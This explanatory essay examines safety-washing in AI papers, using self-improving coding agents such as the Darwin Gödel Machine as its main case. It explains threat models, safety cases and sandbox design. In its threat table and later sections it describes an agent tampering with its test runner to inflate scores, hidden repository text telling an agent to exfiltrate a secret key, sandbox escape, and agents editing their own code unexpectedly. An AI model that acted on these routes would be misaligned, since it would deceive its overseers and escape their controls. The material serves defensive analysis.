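# Safety-washing in AI research papers: how to tell substantive safety analysis from performative safety claims

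## What is safety-washing in a research paper?

Safety-washing means presenting AI research as safer, or more useful for safety, than its content supports, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", the older word for misleading environmental claims. In research, it comes up most often in discussions of capabilities papers, whose main result is that an AI system can do more or do something better. Many such papers include a few sentences on safety. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has this one near the end of its abstract: "All experiments were done with safety precautions (e.g., sandboxing, human oversight)."

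### One sentence from an abstract

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a self-improving agent, an AI agent that edits its own code, prompts or tools and keeps the edits that score well. It starts with a single coding agent, a program built around a language model that stays fixed. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent attempts tasks from a coding benchmark and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive too, but high scorers are more likely to become parents. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places the system in a growing group of such systems, between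 the earlier Gödel Agent and the later Huxley-Gödel Machine.

The experiment let a program rewrite itself and then ran the result. The abstract shows that the researchers took at least two kinds of precaution, sandboxing and human oversight. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach or change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the examples of stopping an AI system from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files. Human oversight means that people watch the system and can step in. The same report warns that some decisions come too fast for a person to check, and that people in this role tend to trust the system more than they should. Both terms therefore cover measures that range from strict to nearly meaningless. A reader cannot tell from the abstract alone whether the agents could reach the internet, whether anyone read the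 code changes before they ran, or what accident the precautions were meant to prevent.

That last gap matters most, and closing it requires three terms. A threat model is a statement of who or what could cause which harm, by what route, and under what assumptions. For a self-improving coding agent, one threat model might be that the agent is scored only on coding tests, so nothing discourages an edit that deletes files outside its own folder, and such an edit could damage the machine it runs on. A safeguard is a measure meant to block or reduce a particular harm, such as a sandbox that denies the agent access to the rest of the machine. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If the agent keeps some network access, the residual risk includes any harm it could do with that access.

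Zhang and colleagues supply some of this later in the paper, so the abstract's sentence has some support. In a four-paragraph safety discussion and an ethics statement, they describe strict time limits, limited network access, agents that could not modify the host machine, and an archive that lets a reader trace every change. They also warn that edits selected purely for benchmark scores might introduce vulnerabilities, and that the loop might amplify bad tendencies from one generation to the next. But the precautions only loosely match these worries. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do during the experiment, but it does not find a vulnerability that an edit has left in the agent's code. Finding one depends on monitoring code changes, and they say little about that monitoring except that they do it actively.

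In *Infinity Machine* (2026), by comparison, another self-improving agent runs with the network off by default and a read-only root file system. The scoring code and credentials never enter the agent's environment. The paper explains that this stops the agent from reading its hidden grade or changing how the system grades it. The containment might not hold, but a reader knows which harm it addresses and could try to break it.

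*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the system can also edit its procedure for making edits. Its abstract repeats the stock phrase from the earlier paper, changing "done" to "conducted", and adds a sentence that points to a discussion of what safety entails in this setting. The added sentence is an improvement, but the stock phrase gives very little information about either system, because it fits both equally well even though the second can change more of itself.

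### Where the word comes from

*What Is Greenwashing?*, an explainer from the American environmental organisation NRDC, defines greenwashing as making false or misleading statements about the environmental benefits of a product or practice. It traces the word to a 1986 essay by Jay Westerveld, who had visited a hotel in Fiji that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake, which also saved the hotel money.

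Writers on AI have borrowed the suffix "-washing" more than once. In 2018 MIT Media Lab's *Beware corporate machinewashing of AI* used "machinewashing" for public relations campaigns that give an illusion of positive change "without the verifiable reality". Its examples were the ethical principles and advisory panels of large technology firms. "Ethics-washing" is now common enough that the Oxford philosopher Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, assumes most people know the term. Harcourt compares ethics-washing to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

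Adam Scholl proposed the AI safety version in *Safetywashing*, a short 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. He argued that AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was attracting more money and attention every year, so more people would have an incentive to present their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were. A name would make the habit easier to notice. One commenter replied that the term was already familiar from AI ethics work in 2018. Scholl said he had searched for it before writing and had not seen much, and the commenter guessed that most of those conversations had happened on Twitter and perhaps Slack. The evidence for the earlier use is therefore one person's memory, though it is plausible because "machinewashing" dates from the same year.

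Lizka Vaintrob published a very similar warning on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, having drafted it before she noticed Scholl's post. She was mostly concerned about companies that let the public believe their products are safe, or that safety is a high priority for them, when this isn't true. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) brought the word into the technical literature and narrowed its meaning to cases where capability improvements "are misrepresented as safety advancements".

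### Two different things under one name

That definition covers only one of the two forms of safety-washing in papers, which is presenting capability work as safety work. Ren and colleagues were concerned with benchmarks. They compared safety scores with general capability scores across many models to check whether tests meant to measure safety mostly track capability. If a test does, a developer can train a larger model, get a higher safety score, and announce progress on safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, still uses the term this way.

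Scholl's own example is a company that set out to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As he understood the argument, the work would help alignment because it involved collecting feedback about people's preferences. Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but added that he had spoken to nobody at the company, knew only its website, and might be missing something.

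The other form appears in papers that don't claim to be safety research. Their main result is a capability, and they include a passage on safety that has little substance. It typically offers a token measure, meaning a precaution that is named but not tied to a stated harm, not tested, or both. Recent writers have stretched the word "safety-washing" to cover this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which is about the documents developers publish alongside models anyone can download, applies "safetywashing" to organisations that disclose information or satisfy formal metrics without making anything much safer. It credits the idea to Ren and colleagues, whose own definition was much narrower.

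Safety engineers outside AI already called this problem "paper safety", a term that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) borrows in its critique of safety cases for advanced AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A badly done safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors had already decided.

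When capability work is labeled as safety research, readers need to check whether any safety gain remains after accounting for the general improvement in capabilities. When a capabilities paper includes a thin safety section, they need to check whether the measures it describes would prevent any specific harm.

A single paper can call for both checks. Besides describing their precautions, Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improvement could "in principle" be directed at safety and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs). They also report a preliminary attempt to have the Darwin Gödel Machine develop countermeasures to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods. Their capabilities paper therefore claims to be useful for safety, but the claim is modest and hedged at each step, so one early trial is roughly enough to support it. A press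 release that called the system a safety technology on the same evidence would be safety-washing.

### Why the motive is the wrong thing to look for

The hotel towel sign is the textbook case of greenwashing, but Scholl's view of it is more generous than the usual one. He guesses that the signs do the environment a little good on balance. He is also sure that some of the people who put them up sincerely care, although he suspects that hotels would care less if water and power were cheaper. The sign may be sincere and effective, but it can still mislead guests if they conclude from it that the hotel as a whole is easy on the environment.

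Much the same is true of safety passages in papers. If a research group sets up a sandbox only because it expects reviewers to ask for one, the sandbox will still stop a badly written agent from wiping the group's server. It becomes part of a safety-washed claim only when the group or a reader treats it as evidence for a larger claim, such as that the agent would be safe to release. Capability work labeled as safety can also do some good, since a more capable model may well make fewer careless mistakes, as Ren and colleagues say.

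Neither form requires dishonesty. A researcher can sincerely believe that a method helps with safety without having checked whether a larger model would show the same gain. Ren and colleagues' wording varies on whether someone is responsible. They write in their abstract that capability gains are "misrepresented" as safety progress, which suggests that someone is misrepresenting them. In their introduction, they write that techniques are "misconstrued" as safety research, which could be a careless reader's mistake alone.

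Readers also can't determine motives from the text. "Sandboxing, human oversight" might come from a cautious engineer with one line left in the abstract, an author who copied it from an earlier paper, or someone who hoped to avoid awkward questions. Readers can instead compare the claim with its support by asking exactly what the authors assert and what in the paper would make it true. This comparison doesn't require judging anyone's character, and two readers who disagree about the authors can still agree on how far the claim exceeds its support.

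Another reason for restraint is that the comparison with greenwashing is imperfect. Investigators can measure a factory's emissions, at least roughly, but no comparable measure exists for the safety of an AI system, and researchers disagree about what the word should cover. One team may work on stopping a chatbot from producing sexist text and call that AI safety, while a critic who thinks mainly about human extinction may call the same description safety-washing. Judging the specific claim avoids most of this disagreement over priorities. Evidence can support the claim "Our method reduces sexist outputs on this test", whatever one thinks of its importance. At present, neither that team nor researchers who share the critic's priorities can support the claim "Our method makes AI safe".

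### False comfort, and the cost of false accusations

Vaintrob expects safety-washing to create a false sense of security, which leads people to prepare less than they should. She also expects that a company that gets credit for looking safe will have less reason to make its systems safe, and that people will give labour or money to projects they would avoid if they understood them. Ren and colleagues worry that the research community loses track of its progress when capability gains are mistaken for safety results. Grants meant for safety can then end up paying for work that would have happened anyway. These concerns are reasonable, but most are inferred from incentives and from the comparison with greenwashing. Neither Vaintrob nor Ren and colleagues measured how much money or effort has been misdirected.

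The environmental case also suggests that critics' accusations can make companies reluctant to discuss real environmental work. Nieto-Garcia, Acuti and Khan (2025), in *'Greenhushing' is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins*, found that 62% of 300 British hotels' websites had no information on sustainability and only 2% of the hotels' social media posts mentioned it. Those counts cannot separate hotels that do nothing from hotels that do something and keep quiet. But in the researchers' interviews, marketers in accommodation, food and wellness said they feared being accused of greenwashing, doubted whether their own measures worked, and tended to rely on certificates to communicate their efforts. Bloomberg Law's *Greenhushing Can Keep Costs Higher, Climate Impact X CEO Says* (2025) reports the same fear among companies in the United States and Europe, along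 with a wish to stay out of political fights over climate policy.

It is unclear whether AI researchers react in the same way, but they have an incentive to. Describing a sandbox in detail gives critics something to attack, which an author can avoid by leaving the description out. If critics usually respond to an imperfect safety section with accusations of safety-washing, the easiest fix is to delete the section, and readers then lose the little information they had. Nieto-Garcia and colleagues advise businesses to answer suspicion with specifics, such as figures for how much food waste they have cut.

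Critics of papers can be specific too. Zhang and colleagues, for example, credit "effective mitigations like sandboxing" with helping to keep their experiments within safe bounds, but their safety discussion describes no test of the sandbox. A critic can object to the word "effective", and the researchers could respond by running a test or removing the word.

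## What does a substantive safety analysis contain?

A safety analysis starts by identifying what has to be prevented, because nobody can judge whether a sandbox is "effective" without knowing that. It then works out how the system could do harm, what stands in the way, whether that barrier holds, and what could still go wrong. Much of this work is called threat modelling, and people who build AI agents can take the method almost unchanged from two older fields.

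AI safety analysis borrows the habit of thinking like an attacker from computer security. A security engineer draws a diagram of the system, marks each point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, and asks what an attacker could do there. Safety engineers deal mostly with failures that nobody intends, such as a valve that sticks. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, they go through a system part by part and work out how each part could fail and what would follow. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they start from the losses people want to avoid and work back to the commands that could cause them if given wrongly, late or not at all. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mentions both methods as ways for an AI developer to check that it has not overlooked a major kind of risk. An agent that rewrites its own code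 needs security analysis as well as safety engineering, because it can break things by accident and can also stumble on a way around any restriction that lowers its score.

### A coding agent that rewrites its own tools

Suppose four university researchers build such an agent. It writes code using a commercial language model that the researchers access over the internet and cannot change. Its tools are ordinary scripts that search files, edit them, run tests and delete temporary files. Every night the agent proposes 50 changes to these scripts, tests each one on a sample of bug repairs from public code repositories, and keeps those that raise its score. The experiment lasts 80 nights and runs on a server that other research groups also use. Afterwards the researchers want to publish the best set of tools, along with the program that produced it.

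The researchers first have to decide what counts as the system. If they include only the agent and its scripts, they leave out most of what could go wrong. They should also include the scoring program, since the agent's edits might affect it, along with the shared server, the account with the model's supplier, and the published tools, which will run on strangers' computers. They can leave out the language model's training, because they can neither inspect nor alter it, but they should write down that they are taking the model as they find it. Companies draw similar boundaries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A reader who knows this can see which harms the document doesn't cover.

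The analysis then lists what could be harmed, including the other groups' files, the secret key that lets the agent use the language model at the researchers' expense, and the computers of people who install the tools. The researchers should also list their own result, because an agent that finds a way to inflate its score will leave them reporting an improvement that never happened.

Harm to any of these can start with an accident, the system's own behaviour, a malicious user or outsider, or a later developer who builds on the work. It helps to consider these sources separately because they strain a safeguard in different ways. Accidents are as frequent as the mistakes that cause them, while an attacker searches for a gap that everyone else missed. The agent isn't malicious, but the experiment tries thousands of edits and keeps those that raise the score, so over 80 nights it may find a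 gap in the scoring about as reliably as an attacker would. A later developer may give the tools permissions that the researchers did not grant.

The researchers then trace a route from each source to the thing it could damage. Goemans and colleagues call such a route a risk model and describe it by a threat actor, a harm vector (the means of doing harm) and a target. In their example, an AI system helps someone without technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. For the coding agent, the route might begin with an edit to a settings file that renames the setting holding the name of the folder the clean-up script should empty. The script then reads a blank instead of the folder name and starts deleting from the top of the file system. With the route written out in this detail, the researchers can see two places to interrupt it. The script could refuse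 to run on a blank name, or the researchers could keep anything valuable out of its reach.

A substantive analysis estimates how likely a harmful deletion is and how much damage it would do. The system scores each change by running it, so it runs newly written code 4,000 times. If one change in a thousand mishandles a folder name, the chance that all 4,000 are harmless is 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, but even at one in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad deletion is about 4%, which is a high risk to impose on colleagues who never agreed to the experiment. The severity depends on backups, because an accident would take an afternoon to fix if the server has them but could destroy someone's thesis if it doesn't.

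Rough descriptions, such as likely and damaging but recoverable, are good enough for deciding which routes to deal with first. Goemans and colleagues also use words instead of numbers at the top of their analysis. They argue that nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for the most advanced AI systems, and that offering one would suggest more rigour than the field has.

After identifying the routes to harm, the researchers list each safeguard beside the route it should interrupt. A route without a safeguard is a gap, and a safeguard that matches no route is probably a token measure. The researchers then test each safeguard by trying to cause the harm, using decoys in place of anything valuable, and record what the safeguard fails to stop.

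| Harm route | Safeguard | Test | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident: a faulty clean-up script deletes other groups' files | The scripts run in a container, a sandbox that holds only a disposable copy of the agent's own folder | Run a script that tries to delete everything it can reach, and check decoy files outside the container | A flaw in the container software could let a script out |
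| The system's own behaviour: the agent edits its test runner to skip failing tests, and its score rises | A separate machine does the scoring, with tests the agent cannot edit | Submit a set of tools that cheats in this way, and check that its score stays flat | A repair can pass the tests without fixing the bug |
| Malicious outsider: text hidden in a public repository tells the agent to send out the secret key | A relay outside the container holds the key, and the container can contact only that relay | Plant such an instruction and a fake key, and watch the outgoing traffic | Hidden text could still waste money through the relay, up to a spending cap |
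| Malicious outsider, after publication: a rewritten tool runs commands hidden in file names on a user's computer | A researcher reads every changed line before publication | Slip ten known flaws into a copy, and count how many the reader finds | Some flaws get past the reader |
| Later developer: someone connects the published program to a stronger model with full network access | The published version starts inside the container by default | Install it on a clean machine and check what the agent can reach | Anyone can remove the container, and nobody can recall the program |

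The test with ten planted flaws shows how a paper can give a phrase like "human oversight" some concrete meaning. If the reviewer finds seven of the ten, the researchers know that review catches many such flaws and misses a fair number, but little more, since the result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Readers of the paper would still learn that the review took place, what it looked for and roughly how often it fails.

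All five rows also apply only to this language model, this server and this network configuration. If the supplier replaces the model with a stronger one on night 40, the researchers need to run the tests again, and they should say so in the paper. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a larger version of this problem. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI attributes the added risk to persistence, which gives a model more chances to take an unwanted action. The company paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited use.

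### How much of the table "we used a sandbox" fills

Suppose the researchers write only "we used a sandbox". That roughly fills the safeguard cell in the row on deleted files, since any real sandbox keeps a program away from some files. It may half fill the safeguard cell in the row on the secret key. Some sandboxes restrict the network and others don't, but the agent can reach a key stored inside the sandbox either way.

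The row on skipped tests stays empty because an agent that shares its sandbox with the scoring program can tamper with its score without leaving the sandbox. The two rows on the published tools also stay empty, because that harm happens on other people's computers after the experiment ends. The columns for tests and for what remains are entirely blank. Of the fifteen cells to the right of the harm routes, the sentence fills one and perhaps half of another.

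A sandbox also has a benefit that isn't shown in the table. It limits damage from routes nobody thought to list, such as a script that corrupts files instead of deleting them, so it is more than a formality. But the researchers could tell readers far more, and complete the row on deleted files, with three sentences that would fit in a footnote: "The agent's scripts ran in a container without access to other users' files. A script that tried to delete everything it could reach left all our decoy files intact. We did not look for flaws in the container software itself."

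### Claims, arguments and evidence

A table can reveal gaps, but it does not explain why a test on decoy files should reassure anyone about 4,000 future edits. Safety engineers write out that reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* traces the practice to the United Kingdom, and Goemans and colleagues say it has been used in industries including nuclear energy, offshore development, aviation and railways. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: an objective (what would count as safe enough), an argument, the evidence for it, and a scope (the conditions under which the argument is valid).

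Goemans and colleagues use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, and an argument is the reason the evidence supports it. Claims near the top, such as their claim that the AI system cannot help cyberattackers, are too broad to prove directly. The author keeps breaking such a claim down until each piece is narrow enough to check, such as the claim that the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a particular set of tasks.

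Authors mostly use two methods to make a safety claim easier to assess, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, so that "no unacceptable cyber risk" becomes one claim for each way of causing cyber harm. This works only if the parts cover the whole claim, an assumption the author records as a side-claim. Substitution replaces a claim about something hard to test with a claim about something similar and easier to test. Here the side-claim is that the two things are similar enough.

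Their template, a reusable outline that a developer fills in for its own model, applies this to offensive cyber capabilities. The developer first picks the routes to harm that require the least sophisticated capabilities, reasoning that a model unable to help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones. It then turns each route into measurable tasks. Many of these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text. The developer must give evidence, from experts or baseline experiments, that success in these exercises predicts success in real attacks. Finally, it tests the model, alone or with people using it, and must show that the model cannot raise an attacker to the next tier of skill, for example from no technical expertise to the level of an apprentice.

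The reasoning about "easiest" routes is open to doubt, because language models sometimes succeed at tasks people find hard and fail at tasks people find easy. A safety case can record such doubts as defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. Writing them down shows critics where the argument might be weak. Goemans and colleagues say that some claims in their template might not hold in reality, which would invalidate its conclusion.

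For the coding agent, a small safety case might have as its top claim that 80 nights of the experiment pose no unacceptable risk to the other groups' work. A narrower claim supports this one by stating that no script the agent writes can alter files outside its container. The evidence is the container's configuration and the surviving decoy files. The argument is a substitution, with the researchers' own destructive script standing in for the agent's 4,000 edits. It relies on the side-claim that the researchers' script tries at least as many ways of causing damage as those edits will.

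Now a colleague offers a defeater. The destructive script only deletes things, but an edit could instead write temporary files until the shared disk is full, which would crash the other groups' programs without the agent touching their files. The claim about files still holds, but the top claim, which is about the groups' work, does not. The researchers can honestly repair the argument by limiting the container's disk space and testing that limit, or by narrowing the top claim to match what they have shown. Keeping the broad claim on such narrow evidence would be a small piece of safety-washing, even though every test in the paper took place as described.

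The template argues from inability, meaning that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues distinguish this from control, where the safeguards prevent the harm, and from trustworthiness, where the model could do harm but consistently behaves well. When they wrote in 2024, developers relied largely on inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still counts inability among the types of argument specific to advanced AI, but inability has been much harder to argue for the strongest models in security work since July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues from control. The company cannot yet fully rely on a model's good behaviour during training, so it relies heavily on restricting what the model can reach.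 It says the break-in showed why sandboxing alone is not enough.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post from 28 September 2026, is the most detailed public attempt by a company to say what a safety case for training should contain. OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The post provides guidelines but no safety case for any particular model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

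The guidelines are strongest on testing. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends repeatedly red-teaming its sandboxes, or deliberately attacking them to find gaps. The attackers are checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training, and their targets include every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. A checkpoint is a better stand-in than the university researchers' destructive script because it is an earlier version of the model the sandbox has to contain. The test still relies on the side-claim that a sandbox that contains the checkpoint will also contain the finished model, which may be more capable.

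OpenAI also gives someone the job of finding defeaters. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that another member of the team looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem such as a security hole could invalidate the case, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect immediately. Goemans and colleagues similarly ask for a written procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change.

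The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, either inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express notes. Outsiders will also mostly not see the documents the guidelines describe. According to 卜, internal oversight bodies and auditors get access to the safety cases, while the public gets the findings of investigations into serious incidents. An outside reader can therefore judge whether OpenAI has chosen sensible headings, but cannot judge the arguments under them.

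In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the full version a good aspirational list and "miles ahead" of present practice. But he doubts that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because of what he calls "the enumeration pattern". He does not elaborate, but a familiar problem with enumeration is that addressing listed risks one at a time gives no assurance about risks missing from the list.

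Goemans and colleagues' template has the same difficulty with new kinds of cyberattack, which nobody can list in advance. It relies instead on evidence that the developer is watching for new attacks, will revise the safety case if one appears, and can respond in time. How much an incomplete list matters depends on the system. The university researchers' container will probably confine their agent even if they missed an escape route, because the agent is unlikely to come across a flaw in the container software while repairing bugs. A model skilled enough to search for such flaws may find the route they missed and use it.

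### How much analysis is enough

Few papers need anything like this. Goemans and colleagues do not think that even the company that built a frontier model can currently produce a safety case covering all of its risks, so it would be unreasonable to expect one from a doctoral student writing a theory paper.

In its *Research Ethics*, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires authors to "make a reasonable effort in identifying" risks "directly associated" with their proposed methods, applications or data, and to discuss those risks thoughtfully, with reasons for their decisions. ICML strongly encourages authors to propose mitigations where feasible, but does not require it. Authors need not deal "comprehensively" with every risk, because some lie beyond what a paper can reasonably cover, especially those that appear when someone applies a general-purpose method in "unforeseeable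 or speculative ways". ICML's 2025 rules, in its *Publication Ethics*, already had the same wording.

The text excuses authors only from being comprehensive about unforeseeable or speculative uses of general-purpose methods, so it does not exempt the methods themselves. A program that improves coding agents is a general-purpose method, but a deleted file on the shared server would be a direct result of running the experiment. Flaws in the published tools are also foreseeable, since the researchers publish them for people to use. The row about a later developer is harder to classify. The researchers cannot know who will pick up their program or why, but someone will almost certainly connect it to a newer model, because new models keep coming out and switching to one takes a few minutes. One or two sentences on that seem a reasonable effort. The paper could reasonably leave out a scenario in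 which the program's distant descendants design weapons.

ICML does not say how much effort is reasonable, and no general rule could settle every case. As a working rule, a short statement is adequate if it shows readers that the work creates no specific route to harm, or that a plain fact rules out each route it creates. If the authors rely on a safeguard that might fail, they should also report a test of it and describe the remaining risk.

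By this rule, a theorem about how fast an optimization method converges needs one sentence of safety analysis, or none. The length of the paper and the size of the dataset matter little. A benchmark of 300 arithmetic problems that the authors wrote themselves needs only a remark that it contains no personal data. If the 300 items are instead working attacks on software that people still use, the authors have to explain who can access them and what they did to warn the software's makers.

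The university researchers could also shorten their analysis by changing the experiment. They could run the agent and a small language model on a spare computer with no network connection and nothing else on its disk, and keep the tools unpublished. Two sentences stating those facts would then be enough to address four rows of the table. The researchers would still have to explain how they kept the agent from tampering with its own score.

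The severity of a risk can override all of this. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a night's work needs only a brief mention, but the same chance of helping someone make a pathogen more dangerous calls for a full analysis before the work begins, and perhaps a decision not to publish.

Under the rule, authors judge their own work, and an author who has overlooked a route will write the short statement in good faith. Specific wording makes the mistake easier to catch. A reviewer who reads that the computer had nothing else on its disk can ask whether it was connected to the university network, but one who reads only "we took appropriate precautions" has nothing to ask about.

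## What does "we ran it in a sandbox" establish?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, Hyperagents, are real counterparts of the university researchers' coding agent. Both ran in sandboxes, and their researchers describe the precautions at some length. How much those precautions achieved depends on what the agents could do and what they could reach from inside the sandbox.

### How the two systems work

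The first agent in a Darwin Gödel Machine run has only two tools. One runs commands in a shell, the text interface to an operating system, and the other views and edits files. To improve an agent, Zhang and colleagues give a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, the agent's code and the log of a task the agent failed. o1 proposes one improvement and writes it as a request to a software engineer. The agent then carries out the request on its own code.

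Every new agent attempts ten repair tasks from SWE-bench. If it can still edit code, as about half could, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents get a further 140. Its score then affects how likely it is to become a parent. For an agent that solves a share *a* of its tasks and already has *n* working offspring, the chance is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

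An agent without offspring has a weight of 0.5 if it solves 50% of its tasks and about 0.05 if it solves 20%, so the system is roughly ten times as likely to pick the stronger one. Once the stronger agent has nine working offspring, its weight also falls to 0.05. This keeps the search from concentrating on one early success, but the formula doesn't measure safety.

The run that raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 50.0% took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. When the original agent made all the edits, so that no later agent edited itself, the best score was 39.0%. Self-editing, the part that most needs containing, therefore seems to have contributed a good deal to the result.

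In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues put the program that solves tasks and the program that proposes changes into one codebase, so the agent can also edit the improvement procedure. A one-line starting instruction tells the agent to modify any part of the code. They report that agents wrote their own aids, such as a file of notes on which earlier changes had helped. On Polyglot, a benchmark of coding tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%.

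Improvement procedures that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot also worked on a new subject, building graders for mathematics olympiad solutions. After 50 rounds, the best graders gave the same mark as human experts 63% of the time. The original procedure had a median score of zero.

### The containment claims

When Zhang and colleagues published the Darwin Gödel Machine at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, the abstract still included the sentence about sandboxing and human oversight. They make more specific claims about these precautions in the body of that paper and of *Hyperagents*.

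| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandboxes, with no ability to modify the host machine | Docker containers with a restricted workspace |
| Network | Limited access | No general external access |
| Resources | Strict time and resource limits | Timeouts, memory limits and compute limits |
| Scope | Coding benchmarks and the agent's own Python code | Predefined tasks and metrics in four subjects |
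| Hidden tests | The model that diagnoses failures sees them | The agents cannot see the final test tasks |
| Records | An archive of all code changes | Public logs of prompts, commands, outputs, code changes and failures |
| People | Active monitoring of performance and code changes | Human oversight "throughout all experiments" |

### Files, networks and keys

Isolation addresses the most obvious accident, in which an agent writes a faulty command and wipes someone else's files. The evidence for it in the two papers is mostly the researchers' word. *Hyperagents* does name the technology, Docker, which is widely used software for running programs in containers. The researchers have also published the code for both systems, so a reader with the right skills can look for the containers' settings. This is better evidence than the words "strict" and "carefully", but readers have to do the checking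 themselves. Neither paper's safety discussion reports any attempt to break out of the sandbox.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives a fuller list of what a sandbox for agents should control. Besides files and network access, it includes environment variables and credentials such as passwords and access keys. Environment variables are settings that a program inherits from the machine it starts on, and they often contain credentials. The safety discussions in the two papers cover files and the network, but not where the credentials were.

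Credentials matter because the agents depend on commercial language models. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent's own code calls the model over the internet, and Zhang and colleagues say that all agents ran inside the sandbox. The sandbox must therefore have allowed at least one outbound connection, and the agent must have been able to use the access key, directly or through a relay. The researchers promise to remove keys from the logs they publish, so they evidently thought keys could appear there.

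If the key was inside the sandbox, a badly written agent could have leaked it into a log or run up a large bill even though the container worked as intended. The danger was probably modest, because the tasks came from a fixed, well-known collection and nobody had much reason to plant hostile instructions in it. An experiment that let agents browse the web would need a stronger argument that it was safe.

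The claims about network access are similarly loose. In the shell tool's description, the model reads that it has no internet access through the tool but can install common software packages from a mirror (a copy of a public collection). That text doesn't block the connection. The ethics statement's "limited network access" implies that something else restricted it, but the statement doesn't list the destinations that stayed open. *Hyperagents* reports "no general external network access", where "general" presumably leaves room for the model's supplier and a package mirror. Both exceptions are reasonable, though installing a package can run a stranger's code.

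According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, sandboxing is "only effective if all relevant effects are mediated", meaning that every action that could affect something outside the sandbox has to pass through a mechanism that can refuse it. One of the paper's examples is IronClaw, an agent system that runs tools in a tightly confined environment when the agent calls them directly, but not when it calls them through a separate server. The statement "IronClaw sandboxes its tools" would therefore be true for some users and misleading for others, depending on their setup.

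### Time limits and a narrow task

A time limit deals with programs that never finish. Endless loops were a practical concern in the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose standing instructions to o1 include a warning about a common kind that can leave an agent stuck. If an agent gets stuck despite the warning, the time limit stops it. The safeguard matches the harm well, although the safety discussion doesn't give the length of the limit.

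A time limit is less effective at limiting spending. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and an agent that learns to make several attempts at each task will cost more. In *Hyperagents*, agents could call the model as often as the timeout allowed, so the timeout capped the bill only indirectly. Neither safety discussion mentions a spending limit.

*The AI Scientist*, a 2024 paper about a system that runs machine learning experiments and writes up the results, reported that the system had edited its own code in ways its designers did not intend, and recommended stricter sandboxing. Three of its six authors, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune, went on to work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran with isolation and time limits. The earlier trouble may have led to these precautions, though the shared authorship doesn't prove it. When a safety passage reports a specific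 failure, later researchers can take precautions against it.

The narrow task is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues write that the self-improvement process was confined to raising scores on coding benchmarks by changing the agent's own Python code, and that this limited the possible modifications. But they also point out that Python can express any computation, so the system could potentially build any program. The agent also has access to a shell. The restriction defines the agent's assignment and perhaps which files it may change, but it hardly limits what the changed code can do when it runs.

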